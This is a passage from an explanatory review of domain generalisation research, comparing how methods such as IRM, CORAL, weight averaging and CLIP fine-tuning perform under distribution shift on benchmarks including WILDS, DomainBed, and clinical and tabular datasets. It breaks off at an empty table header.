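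Label noise can also change the relation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy training labels together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. For linear classifiers, they prove a lower bound on the error after a shift and describe the noise and irrelevant features that make that bound large. The label noise in Colored MNIST may therefore partly explain why it is such a hard test.

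A rising line doesn't by itself prove that spurious features help, because the line also depends on which models are plotted. Suppose two models both use $w=1$, and the spurious feature's link to the label reverses at test. The first model's stable feature has mean $y$, and it scores 92.1% in training and 50.0% at test. The second model's stable feature has mean $2y$, and it scores 98.3% and 76.0%. The line through them rises, yet removing the spurious feature would raise test accuracy to 84.1% for the first model and 97.7% for the second. Concluding from a rising line that spurious features help is safe only if the models differ in how much they rely on the spurious feature.

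Pooling different test examples can also hide a failure. If one tenth of the test data has a reversed link and the rest has $a=0.8$, the model with $w=1$ scores 85.9% overall, compared with 84.1% for the model that ignores the spurious feature, but it does no better than guessing on the reversed tenth. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that such pooling can produce accuracy on the line in real benchmarks. They use a search method, OODSelect, to find coherent subsets of test examples where the pattern fails. Coherence matters because a search for examples that accurate models get wrong will always find some by chance.

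Some benchmark designers prefer to avoid changing correlations. *NICO Towards Better Benchmarking for Domain Generalization* (2023) presents low concept shift and high covariate shift as strengths of its NICO++ dataset. This makes the dataset better suited to testing whether a model can recognise objects in new settings than whether it has dropped a spurious feature.

### What this implies for IRM

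With Colored MNIST excluded, IRM's average in DomainBed was below ERM's. If spurious features still help in the test domains of the other datasets, a method that removed them perfectly would also lose accuracy. In the calculation above, removing the spurious feature lowers accuracy by 5.7 points at $a=0.8$. IRM's lower score therefore isn't good evidence that it fails to find stable features.

IRM would get the same score if it had kept the spurious features and damaged the useful ones. The misspecification argument therefore removes evidence against IRM but provides none in its favour. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen says that some critical uses need models that are more robust to spurious correlations. That doesn't show that IRM can provide this robustness.

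The argument also doesn't show that ERM is a bad choice on misspecified benchmarks. Someone whose new domain resembles the test domain of such a benchmark would want the most accurate model there, even if part of its accuracy comes from scenery. A misspecified benchmark is unsuitable for judging whether a method removes spurious features, but it can still correctly measure accuracy on new cameras.

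Evidence for IRM has to come from data where the spurious link weakens sharply or reverses, and results on such data are mixed. IRM beat ERM on all the reversed tests in Grunenwald and colleagues' text study, but in *OoD-Bench* it did so on Colored MNIST and not clearly on NICO or CelebA. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports results on another version of Colored MNIST, where IRM scored 72.0% to ERM's 69.0% with 500 training images, and 91.0% to ERM's 90.0% with 2,000. Training on greyscale images reached 93.0% with the larger set, so there was little room to improve on ERM. The paper argues that methods using group labels or feature statistics have an advantage when the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly, as in Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, and that they should help less on DomainBed's natural images, where the changes are subtle and involve many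 features.

### Disagreement among spurious-correlation benchmarks

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) presents six image datasets in which dog breeds are paired with particular backgrounds during training. In three, each breed has its own background. In the other three, groups of breeds share groups of backgrounds. For example, two breeds might appear on beaches and snow and two others in deserts and jungles, with the backgrounds swapped between the groups at test. Each type has an easy, a medium and a hard version.

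None of the tested methods exceeded 70% accuracy on the hardest version, even though all started from a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. The misclassified images indicated that the networks still relied on backgrounds, so pre-training on ordinary photographs evidently didn't remove this dependence.

Datasets like these meet the requirement that a spurious link should change at test, but Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another. They set out three requirements for a valid benchmark and concluded that some benchmarks in use don't meaningfully measure a method's performance. They also judged several methods too unreliable for widespread use.

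*OoD-Bench* also reports rankings that differ across datasets with correlation shift. RSC was below ERM on Colored MNIST but had the highest accuracy of the 16 algorithms on NICO. IRM was best on Colored MNIST but tied for second-worst on CelebA. Knowing that a problem involves correlation shift therefore isn't enough to pick a method that will beat ERM.

It is easier to say which methods to avoid. DANN had the lowest correlation score in *OoD-Bench*, and according to *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), such methods are weak because they tend to align the spurious attributes themselves. The paper's method beat ERM by 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 on CelebA. The method used some unlabelled images from the test domain, so these gains don't carry over to domain generalisation, but they suggest how much information even a few such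 images can add.

Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to find the benchmark most similar to their own problem and use the method that does best on it. To judge similarity, practitioners have to know roughly which feature is spurious and how its link to the label may change. With that knowledge, they could also try augmenting the images to vary that feature, as Wiles and colleagues recommend.

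## What happens on data from hospitals, satellites and other real settings?

Bell and colleagues' advice to look for the benchmark closest to one's own problem is hard to follow when most benchmarks consist of cartoons, clip art or tinted digits. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in several fields to collect ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. These include camera-trap, tissue, satellite and wheat-field images, as well as molecules, online comments, product reviews and program code. The number of domains per dataset ranges from five hospitals to 120,084 groups of molecules with similar structures.

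Five of the datasets test domain generalisation in the strict sense. In a sixth, CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the domains are the demographic groups that the comments mention. All of these groups also appear in the training data, and the score is the lowest accuracy on any one group. Koh and colleagues call this a subpopulation shift. The other four combine both problems. In FMoW, for example, the training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, and the score is the lowest accuracy across five world regions.

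### How much a real shift costs

A model may be less accurate on new domains than on old ones simply because the new domains are harder. Wheat heads are more difficult to count where they grow close together, so a model might do badly in a densely planted country even if it had trained there. Koh and colleagues checked for this where they had enough data, as they did for FMoW, by training a second model on a mixture of old and new domains and scoring both models on the same test images.

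For camera traps (iWildCam) and tissue images (Camelyon17), they used new data from the training domains instead. This is reasonable for iWildCam, because they split hundreds of cameras at random. Camelyon17 has only one test hospital, which might be unusually difficult. However, the frozen pre-trained network in Galstyan and colleagues' study misclassified only 7.7% of that hospital's images, so difficulty is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

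The table shows ERM's score in distribution, then four methods' scores under the shift. Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms into one score out of 100 and weights every species equally.

| Dataset and score | ERM, in distribution | ERM | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
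| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 48.6% | 32.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 92.2% (all comments) | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |

CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points on iWildCam, the only time any of the three methods beat ERM on the nine datasets with new domains. IRM's score on iWildCam was less than half of ERM's, and on microscope images of cells from new laboratory batches it reached 8.2% accuracy, compared with 29.9% for ERM. The ranking of the methods on Camelyon17 is uncertain because each method's results had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points across runs.

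Poor model selection probably doesn't explain these failures. Koh and colleagues tuned every method on validation data from additional domains, such as a separate set of cameras, and found that this worked at least as well as tuning on validation data from the training domains.

GroupDRO gained 14 points on CivilComments, which fits the theory, since its guarantee covers mixtures of the groups it trained on. CORAL and IRM also did well there, but Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to their implementation, which drew examples from the rare groups more often, so the penalties apparently contributed little.

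WILDS can't show how often real shifts harm performance, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets on which ERM lost a lot of accuracy. They left out other shifts they examined, including restaurant reviews from new users and reviews of new kinds of product, in many cases because the loss was modest.

### Later results on WILDS

WILDS 2.0 added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets but kept the labelled data and scores the same, so later results are comparable with the table above. The best method seems to depend on the dataset. FLYP, a way of fine-tuning a large pre-trained image model, ranks first in Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, with a macro F1 of 46.0. DFR, which retrains a network's final layer on balanced data, ranks first in Wizwand's *Satellite Image Classification on FMoW WILDS*, with a worst-region accuracy of 42.8%, compared with 32.8%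 for both IRM and CORAL and 31.3% for ERM.

These lists are weak evidence about which methods currently lead. Wizwand is a third-party site that collects published scores. The top entries on its camera-trap list date from 2022 and 2023, and all those on its satellite list date from December 2024. The camera-trap list does show that scores depend heavily on the network. ERM alone scores 41.4 with a large network, 10.4 points above its score in the original benchmark, and FLYP adds another 4.6 points.

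*Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports that small changes to the training settings improved the baseline by a relatively large margin, mainly on FMoW. Such changes could easily explain the 1.5-point gap between ERM and IRM on the satellite list. On iWildCam, validation scores were only weakly correlated with test scores, which makes it hard to tell whether a change to a method has helped.

### Intensive care and chest X-rays

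Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared eight algorithms on medical data. Earlier sections covered six of them: ERM, IRM, V-REx, GroupDRO, CORAL and MLDG. The other two are RVP, a close variant of V-REx, and IGA, which aligns gradients across domains. They tried ten random settings of each algorithm and repeated the search five times.

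One task was to predict, from the first 48 hours in intensive care, whether a patient would die in hospital. The data cover 30,680 patients across the United States. The models trained on hospitals in the Midwest, West and Northeast and were tested on hospitals in the South. The other task was to recognise diseases in chest X-rays. For this, the models trained on two American collections and were tested on PadChest, the only collection from outside the country. Both tasks are scored by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

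The shift to southern patients did not harm ERM, which scored 0.879 in the South, compared with 0.852 for a model trained on southern patients. The regional labels were accurate but didn't mark a difference that mattered for prediction, so enforcing invariance could only do harm. Raising the penalty weights lowered the scores significantly.

The X-rays contained a real shift. With training-domain validation, ERM averaged 0.862 over eight diagnoses on PadChest, compared with 0.894 for a model trained on PadChest itself. None of the other methods beat ERM's average. For pneumonia alone, ERM scored 0.718, CORAL 0.756 and the PadChest model 0.841. CORAL's lead over ERM is smaller than the standard deviation of ERM's results (0.053).

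Zhang and colleagues point out that a hospital could train a model on its own patients' data, which beat domain generalisation in almost all their tests. But PadChest, one of the datasets they used, has nearly 100,000 images, and a hospital with a few hundred might not see the same benefit.

### Adding a shortcut on purpose

Zhang and colleagues then added artificial shortcuts to the intensive-care data. The first was an extra input that copied the correct answer, with some errors. The copy was fairly reliable in training but wrong for 90% of patients in the South. They also compared choosing a model on validation data from the training regions with choosing it on patients from hospitals with no recorded region, for whom the copy was wrong half the time.

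| Errors in the copy, three training regions | Validation data | ERM | IRM | Best of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 10%, 20% | Training regions | 0.305 | 0.347 | 0.400 (IGA) |
| 0%, 10%, 20% | Separate hospitals | 0.678 | 0.733 | 0.733 (IRM) |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | Training regions | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.726 (IGA) |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | Separate hospitals | 0.697 | 0.748 | 0.757 (IGA) |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | Training regions | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.872 (CORAL) |
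| 40%, 50%, 60% | Separate hospitals | 0.865 | 0.868 | 0.868 (IRM) |

Without the copy, ERM scores 0.87 to 0.88. All the methods come close to this in the last two rows, because a copy that is wrong about half the time is useless in training and even ERM does not rely on it. In the first row, where the shortcut is strongest, IGA beats ERM by almost 0.1, but its score of 0.400 is still worse than guessing. The specialised methods had a clear advantage only where ERM failed badly, and even there they scored far below a model trained without the shortcut.

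Changing the validation data helped much more than changing the algorithm. It raised ERM's score in the most extreme case from 0.305 to 0.678. The separate hospitals were so useful because Zhang and colleagues had set the shortcut's strength there between its strength in training and its strength in the South. Someone with a real validation hospital wouldn't know whether the same was true of it.

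In a second experiment, they added noise to each patient's recorded weight and shifted it according to whether the patient died. The direction of the shift reversed in the South. ERM's score rose from 0.388 to 0.556 when they varied the size of the shift more across the training regions, leaving one with no shift. RVP, the best method in that case, reached 0.655. But when they doubled the average shift, no method scored above 0.281 with validation on the training regions. An extreme shortcut gives the specialised methods more room to improve on ERM, but these methods don't always do better.

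The third shortcut was gender. Zhang and colleagues discarded patients so that 60% to 80% of the remaining men in each training region had died, but only 5% to 15% of the women. In the South, they reversed the pattern, so that 10% of the men and 50% of the women had died. ERM scored 0.766, and no method was consistently better. Giving the model the patient's gender lowered ERM's score to 0.652, because the model then relied on gender even more. Some methods treated men and women more equally than ERM did, but they generally made worse predictions overall.

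Zhang and colleagues suggest that artificial shortcuts are easier to remove than real ones because artificial ones usually involve a single variable, while hospitals may differ in many small ways at once.

### Tables of records

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) made a similar comparison for data in tables in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, using 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from fields such as finance, education, public policy and health care. They tested standard models for tables, such as gradient-boosted decision trees, as well as robust training and domain generalisation methods. Accuracy under shift rose roughly linearly with accuracy in distribution, as in Miller and colleagues' image datasets.

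Some of the robust methods narrowed the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, but they also lowered in-distribution accuracy. A smaller gap is therefore a poor goal in itself. On FMoW, for example, the self-supervised features lost less accuracy than supervised ones but were still less accurate on the new domain.

The gap was also strongly related to how much the class frequencies changed. If that change is the main problem, correcting the predicted probabilities, as Federici and colleagues did, may help more than learning invariant features. The correction requires an estimate of how common the positive class is in the new domain.

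### When a document's source predicts its label

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the link between a document's source and its label changes. One example is a classifier that looks for mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. For the training data, one site selected notes that were likely to mention it, but later the site sends its ordinary notes. A classifier that has learned to associate that site's abbreviations with substance abuse will then report it too often.

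Tan and colleagues tested 18 algorithms on three text datasets with two sources each. In the training data, positive examples made up 80% of one source and 20% of the other, and the test data reversed these shares. Both classes and both sources were equally common overall. Because both sources appear in training, this isn't domain generalisation in the strict sense. The scores below are accuracies on the worst combination of source and label after the reversal.

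| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| CORAL | 85% | 40% | 49% | 58% |
| CDANN | 87% | 37% | 45% | 56% |
| Upsampling | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Downsampling | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

The two simplest of the 18 remedies, downsampling and upsampling, had the highest averages. Downsampling discards training examples until each label is equally common in each source, while upsampling repeats examples of the rare combinations. With 1,000 documents from each of two sources, downsampling would keep 200 from each of the four combinations of source and label and discard the other 1,200. Once the labels are balanced, knowing the source no longer helps to predict the label, so the classifier is less likely to learn to recognise the source.

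IRM's small gain is unsurprising because its condition conflicts with useful features when class proportions differ this much between domains. CDANN's result is more discouraging. It is designed to enforce class-wise independence, which Tan and colleagues derive as the correct requirement for this shift, yet it did slightly worse on average than ERM. Evidently, a method can target the right condition and still not help if training doesn't achieve it.

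Balancing works only if someone has recorded the source and suspects that it matters. It also requires enough examples of every combination of source and label, which may be impossible with hundreds of sources. Tan and colleagues tested only two sources and two labels at a time, and used a single direction and strength for the link between source and label in training. The standard remedies are not always effective either. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports that seven of them, after limited tuning, changed the results of text safety classifiers on unseen datasets by −1.75 to +0.7 points, too little to close a gap of 8.4 points.

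Tan and colleagues built a series of test sets in which the link between source and label ran from strong in one direction to strong in the other. Across five training runs, worst-group accuracy on the training distribution poorly predicted accuracy once the link was reversed. But accuracy changed almost linearly with the strength of the link, which explained 86% to 97% of the variation in accuracy in the three datasets. For this kind of shift, a hospital could fit this line before using a classifier, then estimate the classifier's accuracy later from how common the label has become at each source.

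### When the domain label misses the cause

A domain label such as "hospital" or "region" records where the data came from, not what changed. The southern intensive-care patients had a new domain label but no harmful shift. In FMoW, Koh and colleagues found differences in accuracy between world regions only when they also tested on later years.

Accuracy can also differ between domains for reasons other than distribution shift. Koh and colleagues used records of police stops in New York to test how well a model could predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Predictions were much worse for some racial groups and locations than for others. Black and Hispanic pedestrians had the worst predictions even though they made up more than 90% of the stops, and training a model specifically on these groups didn't help. Koh and colleagues, who oppose the stop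 policy and any automated version of it, suspect that the records for these groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing. Methods that make features invariant across groups can't correct errors in the records.

In other cases the inputs may lack information the model needs. Koh and colleagues tried to predict where certain proteins bind to DNA in different types of cell. The same stretch of DNA can bind a protein in one type of cell and not in another, because the protein forms different complexes in each. They couldn't train a single model that worked for all the cell types, even with data from all of them. They suggest that the inputs or the models weren't rich enough. A better measurement of the cell's state might help more than a different training objective.

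Camelyon17 is a more hopeful case because the likely cause of its distribution shift is known. Earlier research on similar images suggests that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their tissue slides. A laboratory could therefore vary the stain in its training images instead of relying on an algorithm to learn this variation from a few hospitals. However, Wiles and colleagues found that random colour changes made results on Camelyon17 worse, so the changes would probably have to imitate how real stains differ.

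## How much robustness comes from pre-training and weight averaging?

On the WILDS camera-trap images, training a larger network with ERM improved results far more than any specialised method in the original benchmark did. Like using a larger network, weight averaging and pre-training do not change the training objective, and both have produced larger gains on DomainBed than IRM or alignment.

### Averaging along one training run

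*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averages the parameters that a network passes through during a single training run.

1. Train with ERM and track the loss on held-out images from the training domains.
2. Start averaging when this validation loss stops falling, at step $t_s$, and stop at step $t_e$, when it has stayed well above its value at $t_s$ (1.3 times that value on most datasets).
3. Use the average of the parameters from every step in between:

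$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{t_e-t_s+1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e}\theta_t .$$

Near the end of training, the parameters tend to move around the edge of a low-loss region without settling in the middle. Suppose one parameter $\theta$ jumps between −1 and +1, and the loss is $\theta^2/2$. Each checkpoint has a loss of 0.5, but averaging the two parameter values gives 0, where the loss is zero.

Stochastic weight averaging, an older method, averages a few checkpoints from a fixed period of training. On PACS and VLCS together, it reached 81.6% accuracy on unseen domains, compared with 83.0% for SWAD. Averaging every step over the fixed period gave 81.7%. Choosing the period by validation loss but averaging only every hundredth step gave 82.2%. Choosing the period therefore mattered more than averaging every step, though combining the two worked best.

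### The flat-minimum argument

Cha and colleagues attribute the gain to the shape of the loss around the solution. If a new domain shifts the loss curve slightly, the loss rises more for a network in a narrow valley than for one in a wide valley. For a loss of $\tfrac12c\,\theta^2$, a shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 when the curvature $c$ is 100 and by 0.005 when $c$ is 1.

They make this precise by using the worst training loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the parameters, $\hat R_\gamma(\theta)=\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}\hat R(\theta+\Delta)$. With $m$ training domains and the same labelling rule everywhere, they prove that, with high probability,

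$$R^t(\theta)\;\le\;\hat R_\gamma(\theta)+\frac{1}{2m}\sum_e \mathrm{Div}(P^e,P^t)+\text{a term for limited data},$$

where $\mathrm{Div}$ measures the difference between a training domain and the test domain. A flat solution has a low $\hat R_\gamma$, and on PACS, SWAD's solutions were flatter than those of ERM or SAM, the method that searches for flat regions directly.

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, object that flatness doesn't change the divergence term. Flatness therefore lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is large or absent, and the bound can't explain why averaging helps so much on new domains. They also found that SAM reached about the same flatness as a simple moving average on OfficeHome but was less accurate on the unseen art domain. This result partly conflicts with the flatness results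 on PACS, which used a different measure.

Adding SAM to the moving average made the solution even flatter but less accurate on the new domain, which is stronger evidence that flatness is not the full explanation. Average accuracy over five DomainBed datasets was 66.9% for SWAD alone and 65.5% for SWAD with SAM. Cha and colleagues suspect that SAM makes the averaged checkpoints too similar, which is closer to an argument about combining different models than to one about flatness.

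### Averaging separate runs

Ramé and colleagues develop that second argument in their method, DiWA. They fine-tune the same pre-trained network many times with different hyperparameters, batch orders and random image alterations, then average the final parameters. The runs must share a starting point and use moderate settings. Otherwise their parameters can end up too far apart, and the averaged network may do worse than the individual networks.

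When the parameters are close together, averaging them gives almost the same predictions as averaging the networks' outputs. An average of many noisy predictions is less noisy than one of them. For squared error and $M$ networks, the expected error on a new domain is approximately

$$\text{bias}^2+\frac1M\,\text{variance}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}.$$

The bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible runs. The variance measures how much individual runs scatter around that average, and the covariance measures how much two runs err in the same direction.

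Suppose the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance 0.06, so one network has an expected error of 0.10. If the covariance is 0.02, averaging 20 networks lowers the error to 0.062. If the covariance is 0.05, as it might be for checkpoints from one run, the error falls only to about 0.091. DiWA uses separate runs to keep the covariance low.

The formula also suggests that averaging helps more under diversity shift than under correlation shift. Under diversity shift, the training data don't determine the predictions on the new inputs, so separate runs disagree and the variance is high. Ramé and colleagues prove that variance grows with the MMD between training and test inputs, assuming a very wide network and training examples that are nearly unrelated to one another. Under correlation shift, every run can make the same mistake, and averaging doesn't reduce this shared error, which is bias.

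Colored MNIST shows the second case. When the reversed domain was held out for testing and models were selected on training-domain validation data, ERM scored 10.3% and DiWA 10.6%, because an average of networks that rely on colour also relies on colour. When models were selected using test-domain data, ERM reached 21.5% and IRM 58.5%, while DiWA stayed at 10.6%. This second comparison is slightly unfair to DiWA, because this version averages all 20 runs and so has nothing to select.

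### How much each part adds

SWAD averages 66.9%, which is 3.6 points above the ERM score published with the later version of DomainBed. But Cha and colleagues got 64.2% when they ran ERM themselves, which reduces the gain to 2.7 points. Much of the difference between the two ERM scores comes from DomainNet, where tripling the number of training steps raised ERM from 40.9% to 44.0%.

The DiWA results allow a finer breakdown. These figures are averages over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and DomainNet, using a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet.

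| Training | Accuracy | Change from row above |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, as published for DomainBed | 63.3% | – |
| ERM, run by Ramé and colleagues | 64.6% | +1.3 |
| ERM, fitting the classifier before the whole network | 65.6% | +1.0 |
| Average along one run | 67.1% | +1.5 |
| Average of 20 runs | 67.6% | +0.5 |
| Average of 60 runs | 68.0% | +0.4 |

About half of the 4.7-point improvement therefore comes from better ordinary training. Averaging provides the rest, and most of that is available from a single run. The last row also benefits from more data, because its 60 runs use three different splits of the training domains and the averaged network therefore draws on more images than any one run.

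Averaging the outputs of 20 networks gave 67.2%, close to the 67.6% from averaging their parameters, which supports the ensemble explanation. Averaging parameters also takes much less compute at prediction time, because it runs one network instead of 20. Training the 20 networks adds little compute for anyone who would search that many hyperparameter settings anyway.

Higher accuracy on the training domains doesn't explain SWAD's gain on unseen domains. On PACS, CutMix, which pastes parts of one training image into another, reached 97.6% on new data from the training domains, almost the same as SWAD's 97.7%, but scored 83.8% on unseen domains, compared with 87.1% for SWAD. Domain labels added little to weight averaging. Combining SWAD with CORAL, which uses those labels, raised average accuracy across benchmarks by only 0.4 points, to 67.3%.

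*ERM++* (2023) also tries to improve plain training before changing its objective. It keeps DomainBed's default batch size, learning rate and other settings, adds several components to ERM, and reports a 15% improvement over ERM with vision transformers, a newer type of image network. That figure measures the components' combined effect. *ERM++* also reports that specialised methods do better when they build on the improved baseline than on ordinary ERM. Many published comparisons may therefore have combined a new objective with a baseline that could easily have been improved.

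### Merging models from different domains

SWAD and DiWA average networks that have all trained on the same domains. In *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging*, Chaves, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tune a separate copy of CLIP on each domain and combine the copies without further training. Hospitals could use this approach to share models without sharing scans.

Adding up the changes that fine-tuning made to each copy works badly. On DomainNet, the sum of five copies' changes reached only 5.4% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for CLIP before fine-tuning. On PACS, the sum of three copies' changes reached 93.4%. This pattern suggests that the changes overlap. If fine-tuning changes a parameter by about the same amount in the same direction in every copy, adding the changes overshoots.

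Chaves and colleagues measured this overlap and found it much stronger between models for different domains than between models for different tasks. Their method, SCORE, treats each layer's changes as a matrix.

1. Find the main directions of change in each copy, using singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into its strongest components.
2. Build one set of perpendicular directions that fits all the copies as closely as possible.
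3. Rewrite each copy's changes in terms of these shared directions. Diagonal entries show how strongly a copy uses each direction, and off-diagonal entries show how it mixes them.
4. Keep the diagonal, delete unusually large or small off-diagonal entries, add up the results and apply them to the original network.

Without the deletion, SCORE's average accuracy on eight datasets fell from 65.7% to 7.6%. The full method beat the next-best merging method by 0.7 points and an ensemble of the separate models by 1.1 points.

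The table gives results for two sizes of CLIP. The last column comes from models fine-tuned on the test domain. Scores on the two medical datasets weight all classes equally.

| Dataset | Small CLIP, no fine-tuning | Large CLIP, no fine-tuning | Large CLIP, merged | Large CLIP, trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 94.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| OfficeHome | 79.8% | 88.8% | 91.3% | 96.2% |
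| Terra Incognita | 22.7% | 46.5% | 61.2% | 88.6% |
| Skin lesions | 23.1% | 19.8% | 46.8% | 67.9% |
| Retina photographs | 24.4% | 26.0% | 41.1% | 60.8% |

Merging helped most where CLIP had been weakest. But the main comparison doesn't include a model trained on pooled data from all the training domains, so it doesn't show whether merging can replace ordinary training when all the data is available.

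### Keeping pre-trained features

Like alignment, fine-tuning can discard features that the new domain needs. *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models* (2022) presents MIRO, which penalises this loss. The ideal guide would be a network whose features work in every domain. Nobody has such a network, so MIRO uses the pre-trained one as a substitute. If $\phi_0$ is the pre-trained representation and $\phi$ the one in training, the aim is

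$$\min_{\phi,w}\;\sum_e R^e(w\circ\phi)-\lambda\,I\big(\phi(X);\phi_0(X)\big).$$

The mutual information $I$ is high when the new features still contain the information in the old ones. The network is therefore penalised for discarding old features but not for adding new ones.

MIRO beat ERM by 1.7 points on average over the five DomainBed datasets. Its gains were much larger with CLIP, where the average rose from 61.1% to 73.7% for a vision transformer.

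Later results suggest that this ERM baseline was unusually weak. Gan and Wei (2026) report in *SHED* that CLIP averages 70.2% without fine-tuning, so the ERM training in the MIRO comparison probably made CLIP worse. Their own ERM fine-tuning reached 76.7%, which is 15.6 points above the earlier ERM baseline and 3.0 points above MIRO. They kept CLIP's text encoder fixed and used its features for the class names as the classifier, which may have helped to preserve the original features.

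Specialised methods can still improve on the stronger baseline. Of the eight that Gan and Wei list, five beat ERM, by 1.0 to 2.7 points on average. Their own method subtracts each training domain's average features from those of its images, so that the network compares what differs between classes instead of what the whole domain has in common. On DomainNet it beat ERM by 4.0 points, but replacing the subtraction with ordinary alignment of images and text reduced that gain by only 0.9 points.

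Weight averaging can also protect pre-trained features. WiSE-FT averages the parameters of the original and fine-tuned networks. In *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance*, Li, Min and colleagues (2025) list its scores as 86.3% on OfficeHome and 60.8% on DomainNet, compared with 82.4% and 56.2% for CLIP without fine-tuning.

### What pre-training solves

CLIP can classify an image without training examples for the task. It compares the image's features with text features for phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest phrase. The table compares Gan and Wei's CLIP results with DomainBed's ERM results from July 2020.

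| Dataset | DomainBed's ERM, 2020 | CLIP without fine-tuning | CLIP fine-tuned with ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7% | 96.2% | 96.1% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 81.7% | 83.0% |
| OfficeHome | 67.5% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 57.5% | 59.9% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 33.4% | 60.9% |

The first two columns differ in both the model and the training data. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, while DomainBed's network was trained on ImageNet and then on the benchmark's own training domains. The gap therefore can't be attributed to the variety of CLIP's data alone.

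Changes in artistic style are now a small problem for recognising common objects. On PACS, fine-tuning on the other three styles does not improve CLIP's accuracy. On camera-trap images, however, CLIP without fine-tuning does much worse than the 2020 network, but fine-tuning on the other camera sites raises its accuracy by 27.5 points. Web images probably include few dark, partly hidden animals photographed by an automatic camera.

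A larger model narrows some of these gaps but not others. In the merging study, the larger CLIP was twice as accurate as the smaller one on camera traps but no better on skin lesions. On retina photographs, both scored about as well as random guessing among four classes. Results on the multimodal benchmark were similarly split, with CLIP far ahead of ERM on actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters but behind it on kitchen actions.

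Averages can hide failures within a dataset too. In Li and colleagues' results for DomainNet, CLIP without fine-tuning recognised 82.9% of photographs but only 13.7% of quick drawings. Gan and Wei's method, the best on average in their comparison, reached 21.3% on the drawings. Evidently, neither pre-training nor fine-tuning on the other five domains covers this change of style well.

When some labelled test data are available, pre-training can also contribute more to accuracy than the training domains. Ramé and colleagues fitted a new final layer to 80% of OfficeHome's art images and tested it on the rest. Accuracy was 74.4% with features from ImageNet alone, 74.7% with features fine-tuned on the other three domains using ERM, and 78.1% with DiWA's features. With only 20% of the art images, fine-tuning mattered more, raising accuracy from 61.2% to 68.0% with ERM and 70.4% with DiWA.

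### Are the test domains still unseen?

A leave-one-domain-out test on sketches assumes that the network has never trained on sketches. CLIP almost certainly has, so its score on PACS partly measures performance on a style it was trained on. Fine-tuning methods that stay close to CLIP may then look robust only because CLIP had already trained on the test domain.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies that approach this problem differently. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP on cleaner data, and its performance on shifted data fell. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak and colleagues examined how well a model generalises from examples it learned during pre-training to those it did not. Retraining is the more direct test because it controls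 the network's training data, but it takes a lot of compute at CLIP's scale.

Son and colleagues used two approaches that required fewer resources. They first fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, each scored for how unfamiliar it was relative to ImageNet. Half of this score was based on the images, and half on how much higher CLIP scored the new dataset's class names than ImageNet's. The fine-tuned model tended to do worse on less familiar datasets, with a correlation of −0.76 between unfamiliarity and performance.

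The image half of the score had almost no correlation with performance (−0.10), while the class-name half correlated at −0.61. The difficulty may therefore come more from new classes than from new styles or places, but domain generalisation normally keeps the set of classes fixed. The score also measures distance from ImageNet, so a dataset can count as unfamiliar even if CLIP's original training data included similar images.

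They also tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet's images. They trained it on about 595,000 captioned images to preserve its general abilities, while a gradient reversal layer pushed it to give DomainNet's images the same features as random noise. They trained a control model on the same captioned images without the forgetting step.

| Test data | Original CLIP | Control | After forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
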